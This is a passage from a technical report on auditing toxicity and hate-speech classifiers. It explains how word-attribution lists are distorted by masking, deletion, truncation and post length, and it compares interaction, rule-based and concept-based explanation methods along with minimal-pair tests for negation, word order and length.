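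This average, like others on a word list, changes with the mix of posts. It rises to 3.5 if 80 per cent of the posts have three words and the rest are split evenly between the other two lengths.

### Masking words or deleting them

These contributions assume that the explanation method replaces a missing word with a placeholder of weight 0. The post then keeps its length, so every harmless word gets a contribution of exactly 0 and the method never tests a shorter post.

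Deleting words gives a different result, because the insult counts for more in a shorter post. Deleting one harmless word from the three-word post raises the logit from 2 to 4, so that word gets a score of −2. In the twelve-word post, the same deletion raises the logit by only 0.09. Shapley values also depend on the post's length. If the method deletes words and the empty post has a logit of −2, the insult gets 7.33 in the three-word post and each harmless word gets −1.67. In the twelve-word post, the insult gets 3.10 and each harmless word gets −0.19.

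Deletion therefore does show dilution on the list, but in a misleading way. When a post contains an insult, a harmless word can get a small negative entry, which suggests that the classifier has learned to associate the word with friendly posts. In fact, the word lowered the score only by making the post longer. In posts without the insult, the same word gets 0.

The average Shapley value per word tends to fall as posts get longer, even without dilution, because more words share a change in score that cannot exceed 1. A single word can still have a large attribution in a long post if the other words' attributions are near zero. Lower averages in long posts are therefore weak evidence of dilution unless the attributions of the same word also fall.

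### Words past the reading limit

Classifiers built on BERT usually accept at most 512 tokens, including a start marker and an end marker. If the software cuts off the rest of a post, masking a word beyond the limit doesn't change the model's input, so the word's attribution is exactly 0. An insult that was cut off then looks the same on the list as a harmless word.

Suppose an insult gets an attribution of 0.40 wherever the model processes it, but 30 per cent of its occurrences lie beyond the length limit and get 0. Its average is 0.28, the same as for a word that adds 0.28 every time. Exact zeros among the individual attributions would suggest to the auditor that the text had been cut off, because a word that a neural network has processed rarely gets exactly 0. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, so the zeros could begin after fewer than a hundred words of ordinary English.

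Deleting words can also distort the attributions. When the method deletes an early word, all later words move forward, and the classifier reads the first word that was past its length limit. If that word is an insult, it raises the score, and the method wrongly gives the deleted word a negative attribution.

A platform can avoid truncation by scoring a long text in pieces. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) does this to measure toxicity in peer review comments. It divides texts of more than 510 tokens into overlapping windows of 510, each starting 256 tokens after the one before, and keeps the highest score. A text of 1,000 tokens has three such windows, which together cover the whole text.

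Taking the highest window score creates a new effect of length, because a longer text has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If each of ten windows had a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the classifier would flag 26 per cent of harmless texts of that length. The real figure would be lower, because the classifier tends to make the same mistakes on overlapping windows. Taking the highest score also changes the attributions. When the auditor leaves out one word at a time, an insult outside the highest-scoring window gets an attribution of 0, even though the classifier scored the window containing it.

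### Length as a clue to the label

Suppose another classifier scores harmless posts at 0.25 if they have fewer than ten words and at 0.05 otherwise. If the auditor masks the words of a harmless five-word post, the masked version still has five tokens and still scores 0.25. Since the score doesn't change, there is nothing to divide among the words, and each gets 0. The effect of length shows only in the masked post's score, the baseline, which the word list leaves out.

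If the auditor deletes words instead, the empty post scores 0.25 and a harmless twelve-word post scores 0.05. Shapley's method divides the difference of −0.20 equally among the twelve words, about −0.017 each. Words that are typical of long posts then appear to lower the score slightly.

Real baselines can depend on length too, as the earlier comparison of mask and padding tokens showed.

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that language models began to use length as a clue to the label when the labelled examples in their prompt were longer for one class. On one dataset, a difference of three tokens was enough. The bias grew with the number of examples and was not consistently stronger or weaker in larger models. The study did not cover toxicity, but a platform that adds sample posts to a moderation model's prompt could introduce the same bias.

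The study also distinguishes between cases where length is informative about the task and cases where it reflects how people collected the data. Moderation does not fit neatly into either category. If toxic comments on a site really are shorter, length helps predict the labels there, even though no policy forbids short comments.

### An identity term in short and long posts

In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) measured how a post's length changes the effect of an identity term on Perspective's scores. They added either "#Israel" or "#Juden" (Jews) to the end of each of 679 German posts from Telegram and Twitter that expressed or discussed antisemitism. The table shows two of the scores they measured.

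| | Toxicity | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise with "#Israel" | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Mean rise with "#Juden" | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Posts above 0.5 before the change | 49% | 72% |
| Posts above 0.5 with "#Israel" | 57% | 92% |
| Posts above 0.5 with "#Juden" | 68% | 96% |

The term had less effect in longer posts. It raised the identity attack score by as much as 0.7 in some short posts but hardly changed it in posts above 2,000 characters, so the mean rise of 0.20 gives a poor idea of its effect on either group. The higher scores do not simply reflect better detection, since about a quarter of the antisemitism-related posts in the dataset criticised antisemitism.

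Dilution would explain the pattern, but so would truncation, because the researchers added the term at the end. If Perspective processed only the first 501 characters at the time, the addition could not have affected the score of any longer text. Mihaljević and Steffen report almost no effect above 2,000 characters, which suggests that the limit was higher than 501 or that there was none, but they do not report the average rise for separate ranges of length. The scores of long posts may also have had less room to rise if those posts already mentioned Jews or Israel and scored high. Adding the term at the beginning would help to rule out truncation, because the model would then process it in a post of any length. Only existing users of Perspective could still run that test, until the service closes at the end of 2026.

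### What providers publish about length

Providers have published little that would help an auditor predict such effects. Hartmann and colleagues report that most of the five services in their 2024 audit had a maximum text length, and that OpenAI named 2,000 characters as the optimal length for its service. This advice implies that the quality of the results depends on length, but an auditor can't tell from it whether longer texts score too high or too low.

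As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the service, no longer recommends a text length. It warns that platforms may need to recalibrate score-based policies after upgrades, so they would also have to remeasure any effect of length.

The audit's four datasets differ in their sources, their labels and how openly they express hate, as well as in length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the longer texts in Civil Comments, which averaged 48 words, improved the performance of all five services. Longer comments can contain more evidence of what the writer means, but OpenAI's AUC was about 0.87 on Civil Comments, ToxiGen and HateXplain alike. A comment of 48 words is also short enough that truncation would rarely matter.

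### Measurements on newer models

Adding harmless text to a harmful post can lower its score, even in newer systems. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 moderation models that screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. On average, the models caught 76 per cent of harmful texts of about 250 words, but only 25 per cent of those of about 32,000 words. The drop ranged from 15 to 86 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. The share of harmless texts that the models passed fell by only 1.3 points on average, so the main result was under-moderation. A word list based on flagged posts would leave out the texts in which the harmful words had lost their effect on the score.

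The researchers also measured how much of the drop came from length itself. When the whole text was harmful, the share that the models caught fell by 18 points instead of 51. Most of the loss therefore came from harmless text diluting the harmful part, and the rest may be partly due to limits on how much text the models can read.

These models combine information from different tokens using attention weights that add up to 1, so, as in the invented averaging classifier, a longer text divides the same total among more tokens. In six of the models, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original size as the texts became 128 times as long. Plain averaging would have reduced the share of a fixed-length passage much more.

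Scoring long texts in segments largely removed the problem, though it takes more computation. For the same six models, the F1 score for harmful texts fell from 83 at the shortest length to 40 at the longest. When the models checked each segment separately and the whole text was flagged if any segment was harmful, the score fell only from 85 to 79.

Most social media comments are much shorter than the shortest texts in this study, so the results matter more for long posts, discussion threads and conversations with chatbots. Developers have begun to test such inputs. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes tests of a moderation model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

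Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, used material closer to ordinary comments. They gave three open language models numbered lists of sentences from datasets of toxic, offensive and hateful posts, and asked which sentences were harmful. When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked were harmless. The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the true number, but they often picked the wrong sentences.

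Classifying sentences one at a time was not always better. Llama-3-8B caught 98 per cent of the toxic sentences that way, but only 28 per cent of the sentences it flagged were toxic. For hateful or offensive content, its macro-F1 was slightly higher when it classified sentences in a list where 5 to 10 per cent were harmful than when it classified them separately, because it flagged fewer harmless sentences.

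The lists consisted of unrelated sentences, so they lacked the context of a real thread. The models also had to identify each harmful sentence, which moderation does not require. A model that misses several harmful sentences in a thread might still give the whole thread a high score.

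## Which tests reveal what a word list leaves out?

To find effects that a word list leaves out, an auditor can measure groups of words together, extract rules that combine several words or ideas, or submit sentences that differ only in negation, word order or length. The first two methods can reveal combinations that nobody suspected. Hand-written sentences need far fewer queries, but someone has to think of each test first.

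### What two words do together

The interaction of two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

I(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none),

where f(A, B) is the score with both words and f(none) is the score with neither. For the invented classifier that handles negation,

I(not, stupid) = 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.85 + 0.05 = −0.70

I(not, clever) = 0.75 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.70.

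For the classifier that ignores negation, both interactions are 0. Four queries per phrase can therefore distinguish two classifiers whose word lists have the same entry for "not". A list of word pairs also has separate entries for −0.70 and +0.70, so they do not cancel. But each pair occurs in fewer posts than either of its words, so its average is based on less evidence.

A negative interaction can occur without negation. The identity term and the insult in the earlier invented post have an interaction of 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.85 + 0.05 = −0.30, because the insult alone already produces most of the increase in the score. The auditor has to look at all four scores to tell the cases apart. Adding "not" lowers the score of "stupid", whereas adding the identity term raises the score of the insult from 0.85 to 0.95.

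The result also depends on whether the auditor uses scores or logits. Suppose an empty post has a logit of −1 and each of two insults adds 2. The insults' interaction is 0 on the logit scale but −0.24 on the score scale, because the score rises more slowly as it approaches 1.

### Searching through millions of groups

A post of 40 tokens contains 780 pairs of tokens and 658,008 groups of five. A post of 100 tokens has about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that measure every group become impractical at around 20 tokens, and introduces a method for texts of up to about 1,000 words.

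SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few groups have much effect. It describes the classifier's output for every possible set S of remaining words as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T).

The sum runs over all groups T, |S ∩ T| is the number of words that S and T share, and F(T) measures the importance of T. For a post of two words, the interaction defined above is 4 × F of the pair. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each important group leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, so the algorithm can identify the group's words without testing every possible group.

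Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of SPEX with the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive weight, which would mislead anyone who applied those weights to another sentence. SPEX instead identifies the two words as a group. The method also works on closed models that report probabilities. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley rolls away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX grouped both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

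*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text with 100 features, and introduces a method that needs about a tenth as many. The method masks random sets of words, trains decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and calculates the group effects from the trees. About 200 group effects were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned.

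The saving also depends on the assumption that an important group usually contains smaller important groups. In samples from a film review task and an image captioning task, removing one member from an important group left another important group more than 80 per cent of the time on average. A classifier that flagged posts containing exactly one of two words would break this pattern, because only the pair would have an effect in the formula above. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do worse on functions without the pattern.

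One test of an explanation method is how well its formula predicts the model's output when random words are removed. On this test, ProxySPEX did roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than a formula with one weight per word. Plain SHAP values did worse than always predicting the average output. However, the test removes about half the words of a text, and platforms rarely have to moderate such fragments. None of the test sets for either method concerned toxicity, and the closest was film reviews.

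Both research teams acknowledge that people find interactions hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that, on a question-answering dataset, Kang and colleagues compared the groups SPEX found with passages that annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators marked passages without grouping them, so the comparison can show that SPEX found the right passages but not that it combined them correctly.

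An auditor who can inspect a model's gradients can also use Integrated Hessians, which extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of words. In an example from *Explaining Explanations* (2020), the two words in "painfully funny" have a large positive interaction. Like SPEX, this method leaves every word in its place and never changes the length of the post, so it cannot test the effect of word order or length.

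### Scoring phrases in hate speech

Integrated Directional Gradients scores whole phrases. It divides importance among sets of words, then scores a phrase by adding up the shares of all the sets it contains, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains. In the master's thesis *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) applied the method to a BERT classifier trained on HateXplain, using a grammatical parser to divide each post into phrases.

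The thesis measures how closely the highlighted words match those that annotators marked. It also measures two aspects of faithfulness: how much confidence the classifier loses without the highlighted words, and how much it keeps with only those words. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Fall without the words | Confidence with only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
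| SHAP | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Directional Gradients, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Directional Gradients, phrases | not measured | 0.13 | 0.72 |

When the methods scored single words, the one that agreed best with people was the least faithful, so an auditor who chose by plausibility would have picked the wrong one. When the same method scored phrases, its scores were about as faithful as SHAP's word scores. But removing a phrase usually removes more text than removing a word. Ballestero Ribó corrected for this, but the thesis does not compare the phrase scores with those of any other phrase-level method.

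The method's scores also cannot show when one word cancels another, because a score is never negative and a phrase must score at least as much as its separate parts combined. "Not stupid" can therefore never score lower than "stupid", even if "not" cancels the insult. The thesis's diagrams do, however, mark phrases that count as evidence against hate.

### Retraining with a penalty on identity terms

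Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured identity terms across many contexts and then used the measurements to change the classifier. A language model replaces the words around a term p with plausible alternatives. The importance of the term is its average effect over these versions:

φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x without p)],

where s is the classifier's raw output for hate minus its output for non-hate.

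In a ranking of words by their average importance over test posts from Gab, the top 20 included slurs as well as "muslim", "islam", "jews" and "homosexuality". The top 20 also included "nitrous" and "nihon", probably because BERT splits these words into pieces that begin like a racial slur.

The researchers then retrained the classifier to minimise

L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²,

where L′ is the usual training error, the sum covers the identity terms in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes a term's average effect towards zero but leaves the classifier free to use the term in combination with other words. Deleting the terms from all the texts removes both kinds of information.

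To measure over-moderation, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing 25 identity terms and assumed that, apart from quotations, none was hateful. The table gives averages over ten training runs on the Gab data.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | News articles passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty on the effect in the original post only, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
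| Penalty on the average over contexts, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty on the average over contexts, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Three of the repairs passed about 90 per cent of the articles. Of these, the stronger penalty over many contexts had the highest F1 score on Gab posts. It scored about three points higher than deletion, but single training runs usually vary by at least that much, so a platform that retrained only once might not see the difference.

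After retraining, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, but this is weak evidence of a repair because the training directly minimised the quantity that determines the ranking. The news articles are a more independent test. The new top 20 included words that describe people as diseased or treacherous, such as "infection" and "traitor", but also "alive", "ought" and "stayed", which had risen 5,606 places. Kennedy and colleagues see the new list as a sign that the classifier had learned more from context, but they did not test whether such ordinary words now raise the scores of harmless posts.

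A more recent method instead trains a classifier so that its attributions match the words annotators marked. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, reports closer agreement with annotators and competitive accuracy. After such training, a sensible-looking explanation is less informative to an auditor, because the classifier was trained to produce one.

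### Rules over several words

Anchors can contain more than one word. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give one rule that the model labels a review positive if it contains "not" and "bad", and another that it labels a review negative if it contains "not" and "good". Each rule holds for at least 95 per cent of the variants in which the other words change. LIME had given "not" a positive weight in the review with "bad", so a reader who assumed the same weight in the review with "good" would have misunderstood the model.

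The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step, it samples variants of the text until there is enough evidence to identify which extra word makes the prediction most stable. It stops when the rule meets the required precision. Among rules that qualify, those that apply to more texts rank higher.

Anchors can reveal that a classifier ignores negation. If the classifier flags "not stupid", "stupid" alone will be an anchor, even though "not" should have changed the decision. The guarantee covers only variants that keep the anchored words in their original positions, so the rule about "not" and "bad" is little evidence of how the classifier will treat "The film is bad, not good". According to a guide by the Alan Turing Institute, anchors also explain only individual decisions and require extensive sampling.

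### Rules over concepts

Some of the rules a classifier learns concern an idea that many different words can express. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) studied texts that describe social groups with words of disgust or anger. Such words often occur in abuse, but they do not make a text abusive. A classifier that flags every text containing them will also flag texts by people who describe or condemn discrimination.

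The researchers took 140 hateful HateCheck cases, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". They calculated each classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the area under the resulting curve from 1. The result is 0.50 for a classifier that gives both kinds of text the same scores, and 0 for one that always scores hateful texts 1 and harmless texts 0.

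Two RoBERTa classifiers trained on toxicity data released by Jigsaw and on Civil Comments got 0.40 and 0.41, and a third trained on offensive tweets got 0.50. The third hardly distinguished the hateful texts from the objections to them, and the other two did not do much better over the full range of thresholds. This measure also gives a poor result to a classifier that separates the texts within a narrow range. If all hateful texts scored 0.99 and all harmless ones 0.90, the result would be about 0.46, although a threshold of 0.95 would sort them perfectly.

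For concepts without an existing test set, Nejadgholi and colleagues filled short templates with words for groups and emotions. They found the direction that separates these sentences from random text in the model's internal representation, then measured how the output changes along it. One measure is how often the output rises, and another is how strongly it rises. They report that these measures led to similar conclusions about the three classifiers. To use them, an auditor needs the model's weights and has to name the concept in advance.

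A concept that an auditor finds inside a model may play no part in its decisions. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, address this by building a classifier whose output depends on a small set of learned concepts. They switch off the concepts that most support a decision and compare the effect with switching off the same number at random. On toxicity data, the classifier performed similarly to an ordinary one. They caution that not every learned concept has a clear meaning, and only someone who can retrain the model can add this structure.

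### "If this, despite that"

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract written rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. One such judge wrongly rejected a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation was that, despite the culinary context, the text was harmful because it involved cutting off heads and distressing imagery.

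To produce such an explanation, a second language model proposes concepts for and against the decision. LIME then lists the words that most influenced the judge, and another model discards any concept those words do not support. An algorithm called GloVE then merges similar concepts from many texts into general rules of the form "harmful if this, despite that".

Fidelity is the share of texts on which the rules and the judge give the same answer. The table compares GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from individual words, on IBM's Granite Guardian and on Llama Guard.

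| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
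| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The highest agreement figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because both sets consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labelled everything harmful would nearly always agree with a competent judge. GloVE's rules disagreed with Llama Guard on 40 per cent of texts in XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and on 43 per cent in OpenAI's moderation set. GELPE's slightly higher agreement on these two sets is not a better result, because its F1 scores of 0.08 and 0.28 suggest that it missed most of the texts that Llama Guard labelled harmful.

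The procedure is also subject to LIME's errors, because it checks only that a concept fits the words LIME found. It does not test whether the concept changes the decision. An auditor could test this for the rule about cooking by writing the question with and without the culinary context and comparing the decisions.

In a study with 18 people, those who had read GloVE's rules correctly predicted 60 per cent of the judge's decisions, compared with 58 per cent for those who had read GELPE's. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

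### Minimal pairs for negation

A negation test needs both insults and compliments, to catch a classifier that simply lowers the score whenever "not" appears. Each item can consist of six sentences:

| | Plain | Negated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | He is stupid | He is not stupid | He is also stupid |
| Compliment | He is clever | He is not clever | He is also clever |

The classifier's score should fall when an insult is negated but not when a compliment is negated. The control sentences show how much of the change comes from merely adding a word. People should first decide which sentences the policy forbids, because a mild remark such as "He is not clever" may be acceptable. The auditor should report the share of items for which both score changes are as expected, since an average can hide failures.

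If the negated insult scores as high as the plain one, the classifier has failed on that sentence. Success is harder to generalise, because a classifier that passes 100 randomly chosen items could still fail on around 3 per cent of items of that kind. Passing also does not show that the classifier can handle "hardly", "far from" or a "not" several words before the insult, unless the test includes them. Nor does it show whether the classifier uses grammar or has only learned common phrases such as "not stupid".

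### The same words in another order

Reordering the words in a sentence can test for two faults. Sometimes the new order changes the decision the policy requires, as when the same nine words form either an insult or an objection to one. If both versions get the same score, the classifier has not used their order. In other cases the correct decision stays the same, as with "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". A large difference between these scores means that word position affects the score in a way the policy does not justify.

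Auditors should submit every sentence at least twice, because some language models give different verdicts on the same text. A consistent difference in score between two word orders shows that order affects the score, but not that the classifier identifies who did what to whom.

Swapping words at random reveals much less. When Gajcin and colleagues did this to samples of 100 texts, the accuracy of Granite Guardian and Llama Guard changed by no more than two percentage points. The models may not have used word order, the swaps may have left the correct answer unchanged, or new errors and new correct answers may have cancelled each other out.

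### One sentence at several lengths

To measure the effect of length, an auditor can place the same sentence in neutral text of, say, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. The sentence should appear at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and the auditor should also score the neutral text alone. The pattern of results suggests a cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score of a harmful sentence falls gradually in every position | Dilution |
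| The score drops to that of the neutral text once the sentence lies beyond a certain point | Truncation |
| The score of the neutral text alone changes with its length | Length as a shortcut |

Several causes can operate at once, and the neutral text may itself have an effect, so the auditor should repeat the test with different topics. The test should also include a harmless sentence with an identity term, to show whether the classifier over-moderates short posts more than long ones.

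Gajcin and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test, adding unrelated text before and after each sample. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points on OpenAI's moderation set and 18 points on HarmBench, while Llama Guard's fell by 2 and 12 points. The added text changed the length, the subject matter and the position of the original text all at once, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the drops.

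### Putting the audit in order

An audit can begin with a word list and use the more specific tests to check and extend it:

1. Record the model version and threshold, and measure how much scores vary when the same text is submitted again.
2. Build a signed word list from both flagged and passed posts, with the number of occurrences and the spread of each word's attributions.
3. Replace the highest-ranked words in real posts and measure the change in score. Discard entries that have no effect.
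4. Run the tests of negation, order and length, using words from the list as well as words that are not on it.
5. Apply a group method to posts whose scores the earlier steps do not explain. An auditor who can train a model can first plant a two-word rule and check that the method finds it.
6. After any retraining, repeat the audit with new sentences.

The table estimates how long one round takes for posts of 40 tokens at one query per second. The word list uses the fastest method, which leaves out one word at a time and can miss redundant words. SHAP would take several times as long.

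| Step | Example | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1,000 posts | 41,000 | 11 hours |
| Edits | 50 words in 40 posts each, before and after | 4,000 | 67 minutes |
| Negation | 100 items of six sentences | 600 | 10 minutes |
| Order | 200 pairs, each submitted twice | 800 | 13 minutes |
| Length | 50 sentences in 16 versions, plus 50 neutral texts | 850 | 14 minutes |
| Word groups (ProxySPEX) | 50 posts | 85,000 | 24 hours |

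The tests of negation, order and length together take about 5 per cent as many queries as the word list. Most of the work is in writing the sentences and agreeing on the correct decisions.

An auditor can carry out all these steps by querying the service if it returns scores. If it returns only decisions, the auditor needs more sentences, including some that the service only just flags. Integrated Directional Gradients and the internal concept measures require access to the model's weights, and the penalty used by Kennedy and colleagues also requires retraining the model.

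Auditors who repeat the tests after retraining should include words that have risen on the new list, such as "stayed" in the Gab experiment. They should also use new sentences, because developers may have trained on the old ones, and test models from more than one training run. Kennedy and colleagues' unrepaired classifier passed 77.8 per cent of the news articles on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so a single new model could look better or worse by chance.

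Direct tests cover only the structures that someone thought to include. A classifier could pass every test of negation, order and length and still misjudge sarcasm, quotations or posts that mix two languages. Auditors can use group methods to identify some missing tests, but only for word combinations that occur in the posts being explained. They can find others by having people review a random sample of the classifier's decisions, including posts it allowed, and by writing new test pairs for any errors that the existing tests do not predict.
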